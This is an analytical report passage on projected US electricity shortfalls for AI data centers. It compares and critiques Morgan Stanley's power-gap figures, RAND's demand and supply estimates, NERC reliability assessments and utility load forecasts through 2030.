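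Shipment forecasts are uncertain. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and projected about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab, which attributes the difference to assumptions about shipments. The energy research firm BNEF expects about 118 GW of US data center demand by 2030 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Chip buyers place orders only six months to two years ahead, so the models' 2030 projections all depend on guesses about sales. Berkeley Lab also does not model limits on grid power, so its 148 GW is what the expected chips would need, whether or not utilities can supply it.

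### How Morgan Stanley calculates the gap

Morgan Stanley's early projections were much smaller. *Powering GenAI* (Byrd, Duverce and colleagues, January 2024) projected that generative AI would use 224 TWh worldwide in 2027, an average of 26 GW. It assumed that AI chips would be in use 60% of the time. Raising this to 90% increased the result by half, and lowering it to 50% cut it by a sixth. The results changed in exact proportion to chip use, which suggests that the model assumed idle chips draw no power. If they draw 20% of full power, as Berkeley Lab assumes, going from 60% to 90% would add only about 35%.

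Morgan Stanley later turned its demand model into an estimate of a US shortfall. *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026) describes the workbook that the bank sent to clients in June 2026. The bank takes its semiconductor analysts' forecast of chip shipments and divides it by eight to get the number of servers. It multiplies that number by the rated power of actual servers, which ranges from 8.4 kilowatts with Nvidia's H100 chips to 14.7 kilowatts with the newer Rubin chips. It then adds 10% for storage, allows for cooling and assigns 60% of the total to the US. Waggs is an anonymous blogger, but the main figures match those in other coverage.

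For 2026 to 2028, the subtraction is:

67.6 GW wanted − 14.85 GW under construction − 15 GW of spare grid capacity = 37.7 GW

The middle figure is 75% of the 19.8 GW under construction, because Morgan Stanley expects that some projects won't be finished. The Motley Fool's *Morgan Stanley Says AI Data Centers Face a 38-Gigawatt Power Gap* (2026) gives the same calculation with rounded numbers.

Because the gap is demand minus supply, an error in demand causes a proportionally larger error in the gap. If the chips needed 20% less power than expected, demand would fall to 54 GW, but the gap would fall by more than a third, to 24 GW. Berkeley Lab's forecast provides a rough check on the demand estimate. In its central case, data centers use about 230 TWh more in 2028 than in 2025, which corresponds to 52 GW of new connections. With Morgan Stanley's estimates of supply, that would leave a gap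 of about 22 GW. Berkeley Lab's data is older, and chip sales forecasts have risen since, but the comparison shows that two careful estimates made with the same method can differ by 15 GW over three years.

### Revisions since November 2025

The gap has changed with almost every publication, and so has the period it covers.

| Published | Period | Demand | Construction and spare grid | Gap before faster sources | Gap after them |
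|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2025–2028 | 69 GW | 25 GW | 44 GW | 13 GW |
| December 2025 | 2025–2028 | – | – | 47 GW | – |
| February and March 2026 | Through 2028 | 74 GW | 25 GW | 49 GW | 9–18 GW |
| June to August 2026 | 2026–2028 | 68 GW | 30 GW | 38 GW | 11 GW in the low case |
| October 2026 | Through 2028 | about 94 GW | – | – | 32 GW |

The news site Aigazine breaks down the November 2025 supply estimate into 10 GW from dedicated power projects and 15 GW from spare grid capacity. In December, Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of the gap to 47 GW because its analysts expected Nvidia to sell more chips, according to *Investing.com*'s *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025). In February, the bank's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) put demand at 74 GW and the gap at about 49 GW. Estimated supply was still 25 GW,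 as in November, so the whole increase in the gap from 44 to 49 GW came from higher projected demand.

Morgan Stanley's estimate of the shortfall fell to 38 GW in the summer, but this reflected little improvement. The bank had removed 2025 from the period, which took a year of demand out of the total, and it counted 5 GW more from projects already under way.

### The gap left after faster sources of power

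The larger figures all exclude what Morgan Stanley calls "time-to-power" solutions, which are ways to get electricity without waiting for an ordinary grid connection. *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) reports that in its November 2025 note the bank expected 15 to 20 GW from gas turbines, 5 to 8 GW from fuel cells and 5 to 15 GW from data centers at nuclear plants. Developers could also convert bitcoin mines, which by the bank's count have almost 20 GW of firm grid connections at large sites. After these additions, the bank expected a gap of about 13 GW. *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the bank's March estimate of that gap as 9 to 18 GW, or 12 to 25% of the power needed.

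Converted mines and nuclear sites can power data centers but add little to the country's supply. A converted mine uses power that the miner used before. If a data center takes the output of an existing reactor, its previous customers need power from elsewhere.

By June 2026, the bank expected the faster sources to provide 27 to 46 GW after allowing for the chance that each would fail. Through 2028, US data centers would be about 11 GW short at the low end of that range, about 1 GW short at the midpoint, and have 8 GW to spare at the high end. Waggs reports that the bank considered the low end more likely, so 11 GW was a reasonable reading of its view, though a pessimistic one. A 20% cut in chip demand would have eliminated the 11 GW shortfall.

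Headlines usually quote the shortfall before these additions. In November 2025, Longport's *Concerns Behind the AI Boom* compared the shortfall to 44 nuclear power plants, although the bank expected a shortfall of about 13 GW. A Motley Fool article called the 38 GW a shortage but also cited the bank's estimate of 15 to 20 GW from gas turbines. Lichtenberg's *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (2026) was more careful, stating that the 38 GW came before any new time-to-power solutions. The larger number is useful for estimating how much power developers must find outside the normal connection process, but not how many data centers will have no power.

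The headline figures published since September already account for some on-site power. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Sees a 33-GW AI Power Shortfall* reported a gap of 33 GW through 2028 after on-site generation. In October, EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) gave 32 GW, or 34% of developers' needs, after gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear power. The comparable earlier figure is 11 GW, so the outlook seems to have become much worse, although a comparison with August's 38 GW would suggest that the shortage had eased. The 34% share implies demand of about 94 GW, up from 68 GW, which would explain the whole increase in the gap.

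Even that comparison may exaggerate the change. Cailianshe's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese financial news column, reports Morgan Stanley's October calculation for 2026 to 2029. From demand of 160 GW, the bank subtracts 21.8 GW for projects under construction with grid connections, 36.2 GW of other grid capacity, 22.8 GW of on-site equipment that developers have already bought and 2.8 GW of nuclear power, which leaves about 76.5 GW. It expects fuel cells, gas engines and turbines to fill most of this gap, and treats that as part of a $240 billion market for their manufacturers. In June, the bank had also subtracted equipment it expected developers to buy. If it did not do so for the 32 GW figure through 2028, that figure is closer to an estimate of the generating equipment developers have yet to buy than to a forecast of a power shortage.

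Developers have a strong reason to make those purchases. Morgan Stanley estimates that getting power a year earlier saves about $4,500 per kilowatt in idle computing equipment, which can justify paying much more for on-site electricity. Its model of the world equipment market projects enough generators for data centers in 2027 and 2028, but a shortage of about 15 GW in 2029.

### Morgan Stanley's business interest

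Morgan Stanley sells investment research and raises money for companies, and it discloses that it does business with companies its analysts cover. Its 2024 paper on AI power recommended 14 stocks, including the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy. In its November 2025 list of solutions, the 5 to 8 GW from fuel cells would all come from Bloom, and in October 2026 the bank ranked Bloom's fuel cells first among five on-site technologies. *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025) estimated that data center builders would need $1.5 trillion of outside capital through 2028. Investment banks earn fees for arranging such financing.

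A large gap helps sell both the shares and the loans. This probably affects which number the bank promotes more than how it calculates the gap. Its February web page for investors and companies gives the 49 GW gap but not what would remain after the faster sources. But investors can check the bank's forecasts against actual chip sales, and research organizations with less at stake also expect rapid growth. The market research firm TrendForce, in *AI Server Boom Outpaces U.S. Grid Buildout* (2026), finds that chip shipments imply more demand than the US grid can deliver and that the difference widens by 2028. This supports Morgan Stanley's forecast of a shortfall but doesn't confirm its size.

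### Whether companies will buy chips they cannot power

A more basic objection to any shortfall calculated from chip sales is that companies will not keep buying expensive chips they can't switch on. If they expect to be short of power, they will order fewer chips, put them in other countries or use them to replace older ones in buildings that already have power. Each of these responses shrinks the shortfall without new power plants. Morgan Stanley accepts part of this objection. It warned in October that customers without power might delay deliveries or cancel orders, and the June workbook listed data centers being unable to absorb the chips as its top risk.

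The 32 GW of chips will not sit unused in warehouses in 2028, because most of the chips forecast for that year do not exist yet and buyers have time to change their plans. The gap between forecast chips and available power may still measure a real loss, depending on what the chip forecast assumes. If it represents what companies would buy with unlimited power, the gap is computing capacity that the US would otherwise have had, even if nobody orders the chips. If the analysts have already lowered their sales forecasts because of power limits, the remaining gap means that they expect more power than the bank's energy team does, and one of the two is wrong. The gap also overstates the effect of power limits if chip production or financing would have limited growth sooner.

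Morgan Stanley forecasts delays much smaller than the power shortfall it projects. In November 2026 it estimated that about 5 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2028 would open in 2029 instead, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity* (2026). The estimate covers only construction delays on scheduled projects, so it leaves out any that developers never scheduled for lack of power. But the bank also expects the large cloud companies to keep their spending plans broadly intact, which suggests it does not expect them to lack a third of the power they need.

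## RAND's estimates of AI demand and of new power supply by 2030

In January 2025, RAND forecast that AI data centers worldwide could need 327 GW by 2030. In a separate study later that year, it estimated that US plans for 300 GW of new generating capacity would provide only 82 GW that planners could count on. Subtracting 82 GW from 327 GW does not give a US shortfall, because the demand figure is worldwide and the supply figure covers only new US capacity.

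### The January 2025 demand forecast

RAND expected AI data centers worldwide to need 10 GW more capacity in 2025, for a total of about 21 GW. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites RAND projections of 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030.

The forecast assumes that the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially, so each year's addition is larger than the last. Demand would have to grow 80% a year to rise from 21 GW in 2025 to 68 GW in 2027, and 69% a year to reach 327 GW in 2030. Almost four-fifths of the 327 GW would arrive after 2027. If growth slowed to 40% a year after 2027, the total in 2030 would be 187 GW.

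So far the world has built AI capacity faster than RAND forecast. Epoch AI estimated 30 GW at the end of 2025, though it may define capacity a little differently. Steady growth between RAND's figures for 2025 and 2027 would give 38 GW at the end of 2026. Epoch's count of large sites suggests about 46 GW by now, and the total would be 60 GW if capacity has doubled since the end of 2025. From either level, growth of only 13 to 48% in 2027 would reach RAND's figure of 68 GW.

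The 2030 figure is much less certain. Reaching 327 GW by the end of that year would take growth of 53 to 63% a year, which is slower than the recent pace, but four years is a long time to sustain it. Most other forecasters expect far less. EPRI and Epoch AI projected a little over 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects AI data centers to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). Tripling Epoch's 30 GW would give 90 GW. In November 2026, the IEA's list of large "AI factories" included 93 sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

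SemiAnalysis's *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) is the main exception. It forecasts that US data centers of all kinds will add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If annual additions grow by the same percentage each year, they total 236 GW over the five years. A US share of 45 to 50% of RAND's 327 GW would be 147 to 164 GW, so RAND's forecast is no longer the highest. RAND's forecast is still best read as the result of a trend continuing without interruption, which is how RAND presented it.

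RAND also forecast that the largest training site could need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if training compute kept growing as it had, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW in 2026, although xAI has not said whether it uses the whole site for one run. The 8 GW forecast is near the middle of EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW. Fairwater, the largest site Epoch tracks, should have 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power in May 2028. From then, the largest site's power would have to double every 13 to 15 months to reach 8 GW by January 2030. Reaching 8 GW by December 2030 would require doubling every 20 to 23 months, which is about the pace of the sites now under construction.

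### From 300 GW of plans to 82 GW

*Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (van Soest, Park and colleagues, 2025) estimates net available capacity, RAND's term for the new supply that remains after deductions for failed projects, retiring plants and unreliable output. TechRepublic gives the totals before and after these deductions.

| Type of supply | Nameplate capacity planned by 2030 | Net available capacity | Share remaining |
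|---|---|---|---|
| Front-of-the-meter (through the public grid) | 151 GW | 33 GW | 22% |
| Behind-the-meter (on the customer's site) | 149 GW | 49 GW | 33% |
| Total | 300 GW | 82 GW | 27% |

The following estimates of each deduction for the grid-connected plants are based on RAND's other published figures. They are approximate and leave out some smaller adjustments.

1. **Planned projects.** Developers had plans for about 1,000 GW, a round number from a video outline of the study on systems-analysis.ru's *Assessing the Additional Power Requirements of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*.
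2. **Completion.** If about 15% of this capacity is finished by 2030, the result is the 151 GW in the table. Berkeley Lab's historical completion rate of 13% is similar.
3. **Accreditation.** If planners accredit about half of the nameplate capacity, 77 GW remains.
4. **Retirements.** In September 2025, RAND estimated that delaying half of the scheduled retirements of gas and coal plants would keep 22 GW available. All of them together would therefore remove about 44 GW, which leaves 33 GW.

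This report infers the order of the first two steps from RAND's finding that raising all completion rates by one percentage point would add 5 GW of available capacity. One percent of 151 GW is only 1.5 GW, so RAND must have applied the rates to a much larger pool. With a pool of 1,000 GW, one percent would be 10 GW, and accrediting half of that would give RAND's 5 GW. TechRepublic instead lists completion rates among the deductions from the 151 GW, which would mean that many of those plants will never be built.

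If this is right, failed projects do not explain most of the 118 GW gap between 151 and 33 GW. About 74 GW is the difference between nameplate and accredited capacity, and 44 GW replaces old plants that close. Faster approvals would not recover either amount, though they could add projects to the 151 GW.

Small changes in the completion rate have a large effect on net grid-connected supply because retirements stay the same. Raising the rate from 15 to 20% would increase the capacity of finished plants by a third. RAND calculates that this would add 26 GW, which would increase net supply by almost 80%, from 33 to 59 GW. Lowering the rate from 15 to 10% would reduce net supply to about 7 GW.

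RAND's September 2025 commentary very likely left out power produced on customers' sites, which would explain why its estimate is so far below the 82 GW. It put net available capacity at about 58 GW after the five-point improvement, which implies only 32 GW without it. The 32 GW is almost identical to the 33 GW of grid-connected supply, and RAND probably had not found another 50 GW within a few months.

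### Whether RAND's estimate is too low

Two other estimates of new grid capacity are higher than RAND's. One comes from *The arithmetic of availability*, written for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, in which Sercy and Reed (2025) expect 118 GW of new capacity to be available at peak by 2030. Like RAND, they start from the interconnection queues, apply past completion rates and adjust each technology for its performance at peak. They do not list retirements among their adjustments, but subtracting the 44 GW of retirements implied by RAND's figures would still leave 74 GW, more than twice RAND's 33 GW. Storage and hybrid plants, such as solar farms with batteries, make up 55 GW of the 118 GW, so the total depends heavily on how much power planners count on from batteries during a long peak.

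The Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC starts from 160 GW of planned capacity that the grid could use. It expects 43 GW to retire, 16 GW to be curtailed (held back from the grid) and 30 GW to run late, which leaves 71 GW on time. Its retirement figure is very close to the one implied by RAND. These comparisons put RAND's grid estimate at the low end, but the three estimates may rest on different definitions of available capacity.

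RAND's net estimate of 49 GW for all on-site (behind-the-meter) supply through 2030 may be out of date too. Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect data centers to buy more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029. They count all the equipment, including any spare units, whereas RAND counts the power it expects to be available at peak. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that developers have turned to on-site power faster than RAND anticipated in 2025.

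### How much of the 82 GW AI could use

AI could not use all 82 GW of the new supply, because other customers need some of it. According to a Department of Energy survey cited by Sercy and Reed, peak demand from everything except data centers will grow by 51 GW between 2025 and 2030. That would leave 31 GW for data centers if the country could pool all its new supply. Planners also need a reserve margin. Sercy and Reed's figures imply one of about 23%, which would reduce the 31 GW to 16 GW.

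However, the country can't pool its supply this way, because a gas plant built to run a data center usually serves that data center first. If data centers had all 49 GW of the behind-the-meter capacity, the grid would have only 33 GW of new supply to meet 51 GW of new demand from everyone else. On-site power at a factory, by contrast, lowers the factory's peak demand on the grid, which may free capacity for a nearby data center.

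The 82 GW also leaves out any spare capacity the grid already had, while Morgan Stanley's estimate includes 15 GW of it. RAND assumes that data centers need full power at all times, but those that agree to cut back at peak hours could connect with less new capacity. The 82 GW is the change in dependable supply for all customers, under one set of assumptions about which projects succeed, so it is neither a maximum nor a minimum for AI.

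### Texas and the rest of the country

RAND found that most planned grid-connected additions are in the area served by ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid. Other regions could gain little net capacity or even lose some. For example, a region might add 10 GW of solar farms, of which planners count on 2 GW at peak demand, and close 5 GW of coal plants. Its total capacity would rise by 5 GW, but it would have 3 GW less to rely on at peak.

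Texas adds plants faster mainly because of a policy called "connect and manage", according to Argus Media. A new plant in Texas can connect without waiting for upgrades to distant parts of the network. If lines become overloaded, ERCOT tells the plant to produce less. Most other regions make developers wait for studies of those upgrades, and RAND has called the resulting backlog "the single largest barrier" to increasing the power available for AI. The Texas policy shifts the risk of congestion to the plant's owner, and congested lines may keep some of the new capacity from reaching customers when they need it.

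Other regions can use little of the Texas surplus because only a few small links connect the ERCOT grid to its neighbors. Data centers have to be built in Texas to use it, and many developers want to build there. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Ascend Analytics that more than 80% of new large customers seeking connections in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030. The shortage is less severe than this suggests, since many of the 410 GW of requests are speculative and even a fifth of them would almost equal Texas's record demand.

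Politics could slow the move to Texas as well. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid pending an audit. BNEF warned that this could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The delayed demand is larger than RAND's net grid-connected supply for the whole country, so much of it would probably have had to wait or rely on off-grid power anyway. But a long pause would hold up data centers in the one region where RAND expects grid supply to grow substantially.

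### Where a data center could use the power

A region with enough power may still have few places where a single customer can get a gigawatt. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 locations: 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants. It evaluated each location's energy supply, surrounding energy system, supporting infrastructure, environmental factors, and local government and community conditions.

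Most of the sites had only moderate potential. The highest-ranked were Stargate and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Stargate's ranking reveals little new, because OpenAI and its partners had already chosen the site and built part of it. State-level totals can mislead because a state may have more than one grid. Pantex, near Amarillo, is on a different grid from ERCOT, so most of the new Texas supply would not reach it.

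The sites that do well tend to have infrastructure that a developer can reuse, such as a retired power plant's high-voltage lines, substation and access to cooling water, which can save years of construction. Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, identify the Rockport coal plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site for expanding supply. They estimate that it could provide 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030, about an eighth of RAND's net grid-connected total. They also name two sites with medium potential that federal investment could improve: the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, and the Wansley power plant in the Southeast. A handful of such sites would help a few companies build very large data centers, but adding 50 or 100 GW would take many more.

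Concentrating data centers where connections already exist can destabilize the grid. In July 2024, a voltage disturbance in Northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to disconnect at once, leaving the grid with 1,500 MW more power than it needed. Operators had to make emergency adjustments. The region had enough generation at the time, so more power plants would not have prevented the incident.

### What reforms could add before 2030

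RAND has published two sets of estimates of how much more capacity the US could get. In September 2025, it estimated gains of up to 64 GW from connecting the most dependable types of plant first, up to 63 GW from speeding up projects that were ready to build, and up to 30 GW from adding batteries to all solar and wind farms. These gains overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. For example, a battery project with a signed connection agreement could count toward both of the first two.

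RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (June 2026) starts with 66 barriers to new power and selects the 17 that policymakers could plausibly address by 2030 and in which the federal government has a meaningful role. It sorts these 17 into four groups.

| Reform | Main changes | Estimated gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection | Reuse existing connections, make costs and spare capacity more visible | 65–130 GW |
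| Supplemental generation | Let backup and on-site generators support the grid in emergencies | 11–106 GW |
| Permitting | Faster environmental reviews, use of federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Existing power lines | Equipment and software that let lines carry more power | 0–7 GW |
| All four | | 92–297 GW |

The high end would be almost 40% of the record US peak demand of 760 GW, set in July 2025. It is the sum of the four high estimates, and 92 GW is the sum of the low ones. RAND emphasizes that the barriers affect one another, and that faster permits will do little if projects then wait for a connection. A gas plant on federal land, for example, might need both a faster permit and a faster connection. If both estimates include that plant, the total counts it twice, and the plant may not open at all if only one reform succeeds.

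Supplemental generation accounts for nearly half the width of the combined range. Much of this capacity already exists as backup generators, so regulators could make it available without waiting for construction. But it would run only when the grid is under stress, and how much it adds depends on how many owners agree to take part.

The interconnection estimate is the largest and includes some of the quickest options, two of which avoid much of the ordinary queue. In surplus interconnection, a new plant shares an existing plant's connection. For example, a solar farm with a 500 MW connection doesn't use it after dark, so a battery on the same site could use it to supply the evening peak. In generator replacement, a new plant takes over the connection of one that is closing.

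Even so, the 65 GW minimum would be hard to reach. At RAND's earlier rate of 5 GW for each percentage point, it would be equivalent to raising completion rates by 13 points, nearly doubling them. The largest improvement in RAND's 2025 calculation was five points. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because surplus connections could also bring in projects from outside the existing queue, but the newer one assumes much more change in less time.

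The main reason to doubt the higher figures is that reforms may take too long to add power by 2030. If regulators finished a reform at the end of 2027, a plant that still needed a one-year study and two years of construction would open at the end of 2030. Permitting reform would therefore add more power in the early 2030s than by 2030, except from projects that are otherwise ready to build. None of the four groups deals directly with shortages of electrical equipment, the subject of RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026).

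A more realistic gain by the end of 2030 is perhaps 25 to 75 GW, if regulators make the main changes in 2027. The lower figure is close to RAND's estimate of 26 GW from a five-point rise in completion rates. The higher figure is roughly the sum of RAND's minimum estimates for interconnection and supplemental generation. If regulators wait until 2028 or later, most of the gain from new plants will come too late to add to AI's power supply this decade.

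## National reliability assessments and the doubt about load forecasts

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) assesses the power supply region by region. In January 2026, it projected that five US regions would be at high risk of shortages by 2030. In May 2026, it reported a large increase in supply and a safer outlook for the summer than in 2025. The outlook for the rest of the decade depends on power plants that do not yet have connection agreements and on how much power new data centers will actually use.

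### How NERC labels a region high risk

NERC is a nonprofit that sets and enforces reliability standards for the grids of the US, Canada and a small part of Mexico. FERC oversees its work in the US. Each year NERC collects forecasts from utilities and grid operators in 23 areas and compares supply with demand over the next ten years. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) uses forecasts from July 2025 and gives each area a risk label for every year from 2026 to 2030.

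Planners simulate every hour of 2027 and 2029, allowing for variations in demand and in the output of power plants. They also compare each year's reserve margin with a target. NERC considers an area at high risk if any of the following is true:

- The simulation shows an average of more than 2.4 hours of shortages a year, which is equivalent to one day in ten years.
- The shortages leave more than 0.002% of the year's electricity demand unmet.
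- The area misses the target set by its regulator or grid operator, which usually allows one supply failure in ten years.

An area at elevated risk meets its targets but could run short in extreme weather. An area at normal risk should have enough power even then.

### The January 2026 assessment

NERC expects summer peak demand in North America to grow by 224 GW over ten years, up from forecasts of 132 GW in its previous assessment, 80 GW in 2023 and 55 GW in 2022. Data centers account for most of the new growth. The 224 GW covers all customers, not only data centers, across the US, Canada and part of Mexico.

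NERC found elevated or high risk in 13 of the 23 areas. The five at high risk are all in the US.

| Area | High risk from | Expected shortages in 2029 | Reserve margin in 2030 | Target margin in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISO (much of the central US) | 2028 | 6.6 hours | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| PJM | 2029 | 10.0 hours | 13.9% | 26.3% |
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | 2029 | 3.6 hours | 29.9% | 13.8% |
| Great Basin | 2029 | 310 hours | 15.2% | 12.3% |
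| Pacific Northwest | 2029 | 85 hours | 15.7% | 15.5% |

The hours for the Great Basin and the Northwest are high, but they can't be compared with the others because the western model does not weight its results by probability. PJM's reserve margin falls furthest below its target. ERCOT's margin is more than twice its target, largely because a 2025 Texas law lets the operator cut off new large customers in an emergency. NERC counts 53 GW of demand reductions in Texas in 2030, up from 13 GW in 2026.

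MISO's rating may already be out of date, because FERC approved a fast-track program for new plants there too late for NERC to include them in the rating. NERC expects the program to provide about 8.6 GW by the winter of 2028–29, which would eliminate a projected shortfall of 7 GW if the plants open on time.

As of early December 2026, this is still NERC's latest ten-year assessment. The next one will use forecasts from July 2026 and include MISO's fast-tracked plants.

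### Why the outlook for 2026 improved

NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026), published in May, was much more positive. Utility Dive reports that the capacity available at the summer peak rose by 58 GW in a year. Solar farms and storage added 31 GW of this, in almost equal parts, and gas plants added 7 GW. Another 19 GW came from other sources and from changes in availability, such as nuclear plants returning from maintenance, so not all of the 58 GW was new construction. Peak demand rose by only about 11 GW, according to Texas RE (2026), the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas. NERC found four areas at risk in extreme heat, down from six in 2025, and expected every area to have enough power in normal summer weather.

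These findings are compatible with the January assessment, which rated MISO at normal risk for 2026 and put PJM and ERCOT at high risk only from 2029. PJM's risk is greatest on winter mornings and evenings, when solar farms produce almost nothing. Four-hour batteries may also fail to recharge fully during several days of extreme cold, as a NERC official explained in POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. After the July 2025 data deadline, PJM added 8.3 GW of summer capacity to its projections for the next seven years, but only 3.4 GW of winter capacity.

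NERC found in November that the grid is also in better shape for this winter, although pipeline and transmission problems could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England (Walton 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

NERC's method also makes the later years look worse than they are likely to be. *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, 2026) found that NERC's assessments had projected falling capacity seven years in a row while actual capacity kept rising. NERC counts future plants only if they are close to certain, which generally means they have signed an interconnection agreement. Many plants that will open in four or five years have not reached that stage, so NERC leaves them out, but it subtracts the old plants expected to close by then.

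NERC tends to expect slightly too much supply one year ahead and too little several years ahead. In January, a NERC official told reporters that capacity had fallen short of projections two years running, according to Utility Dive. Those projections had been made only a year earlier. NERC had expected about 1,104 GW at peak in 2025, but the actual figure was 1,070 GW because some new plants were late and some old ones closed unexpectedly.

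### The Department of Energy's outage projection

The Department of Energy made a far more pessimistic projection in its July 2025 resource adequacy study. It assumed that 104 GW of firm capacity (plants that can run in any weather), mostly coal and gas, would retire by 2030. New plants would add 209 GW of nameplate capacity, only 22 GW of it firm. Under these assumptions, outages would increase from about 8 hours a year to more than 800. Even with no retirements, the model projected around 270 hours.

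The department's 800 hours is 9% of the year, whereas NERC projects ten hours for PJM in 2029. The department made extreme assumptions about supply. NERC expects confirmed and announced retirements to total about 105 GW over ten years, but the department assumed that nearly as much would close in five. It also counted few new plants beyond those already under construction or covered by signed agreements, so its model added very little capacity after 2026. Demand does not explain the difference, because the department assumed that data centers would add 50 GW by 2030, much less than utilities forecast.

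Critics objected that developers would keep building power plants, especially if shortages raised prices. The study is best read as a calculation of what would happen if the country closed its old plants on schedule and started few new ones. It supports keeping some old plants open, as the department has since ordered, but its figure of 800 hours of outages is not a realistic forecast.

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, tested how much the unsigned plants matter. They took projects from Berkeley Lab's queue data, reduced their total capacity in line with past withdrawal rates, and counted only what would be available at peak. They found that the remaining capacity would resolve most of the seasonal shortfalls in NERC's data by 2030, without delaying any retirements.

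This is good evidence that NERC undercounts supply, but it doesn't remove the risk. Brooks and colleagues did the work for environmental groups, and they rely on planned opening dates that developers often miss. The median plant takes about 33 months from agreement to operation, according to Berkeley Lab data that NERC's president cites in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026). So a developer would typically have to sign an agreement by early 2028 to open a plant by the end of 2030. Brooks and colleagues also found enough power for every region only at the summer peak, and only after cutting forecast data center growth by two-thirds.

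### Whether utilities overstate demand

Utilities' forecasts imply that data centers will add about 90 GW to US peak demand between 2025 and 2030. Brooks and colleagues give several reasons to think this is too high. Developers often apply for more sites than they intend to build, and a utility can't see a customer's applications to other utilities, so two utilities may both plan for the same data center. Many utilities also earn a regulated return on what they invest in plants and lines, which gives them a reason to forecast high demand. NERC's forecasts can also include a data center before it has a final connection agreement, although NERC requires one before counting most new power plants.

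These arguments show why forecasts might be too high, but not by how much. There is better evidence from Texas, where ERCOT found that data centers draw much less power than they request. It now cuts new requests by almost 50% in its forecasts. But it based this cut on the early operation of existing sites, and a new data center may draw more as its owner installs more servers. Halving every request could therefore make the 2030 forecast too low.

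ERCOT's forecasts for summer 2026 also show how far off utilities' estimates can be. A forecast that included utilities' figures for large customers put the peak at 112 GW. In April, ERCOT lowered its own projection to between 90.5 and 98 GW, a cut of 13 to 19%. Texas regulators also let ERCOT skip its May report on future capacity while it adjusted its load forecast (ERCOT 2026). PJM also lowered its forecast in January.

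Chip sales are a weaker reason to doubt the load forecasts. Brooks and colleagues cite a May 2024 estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that chip supply would limit the growth of US data centers to 65 GW by 2030, but later forecasts based on chips are mostly higher. Berkeley Lab's central forecast implies that data centers will need about 104 GW more connection capacity in 2030 than in 2024, while their average draw will rise by only 52 GW. By these figures, the utilities' forecast of 90 GW is too low if data centers use nearly all their capacity at peak hours, and much too high if they use half of it.

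The main reply to these doubts is that forecasters have usually underestimated AI's power demand. By the end of 2025, AI worldwide needed more power than Schneider Electric had projected for 2028, and demand has also grown faster than EPRI and RAND expected. This record is a good reason not to dismiss high forecasts of total AI demand, but it is little help in judging whether a particular utility's forecast includes a project that will be built elsewhere.

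Low demand on the grid can also result from the power shortage. NERC lowered some of its near-term forecasts because data centers were connecting more slowly than it expected, while requests for later years kept rising. A data center waiting for a substation draws no power, but its owner still wants the electricity. The cuts are therefore strong evidence that utilities overestimated how much power they would supply by 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI companies want less power in 2030.

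### What a high-risk label means for AI data centers

A high-risk label describes what could happen to all customers if demand grows as forecast and planners do nothing more. John Moura, who directs NERC's assessments, told reporters that the assessments show a "risk trajectory—not certainties". A severe storm in January 2026 led grid operators to declare 26 energy emergencies, but they did not have to cut off any customers to balance supply and demand. About a million people lost power, mainly because ice damaged local lines.

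Even the projected shortages would take little electricity from a data center. In PJM, NERC's figures for 2029 imply an average shortage of 6.8 GW during the ten hours when supply falls short. If all customers shared the cuts in proportion to their use, a data center that runs around the clock would lose the equivalent of about 35 minutes of power a year. These are averages over many simulated years, so a very cold winter could be much worse.

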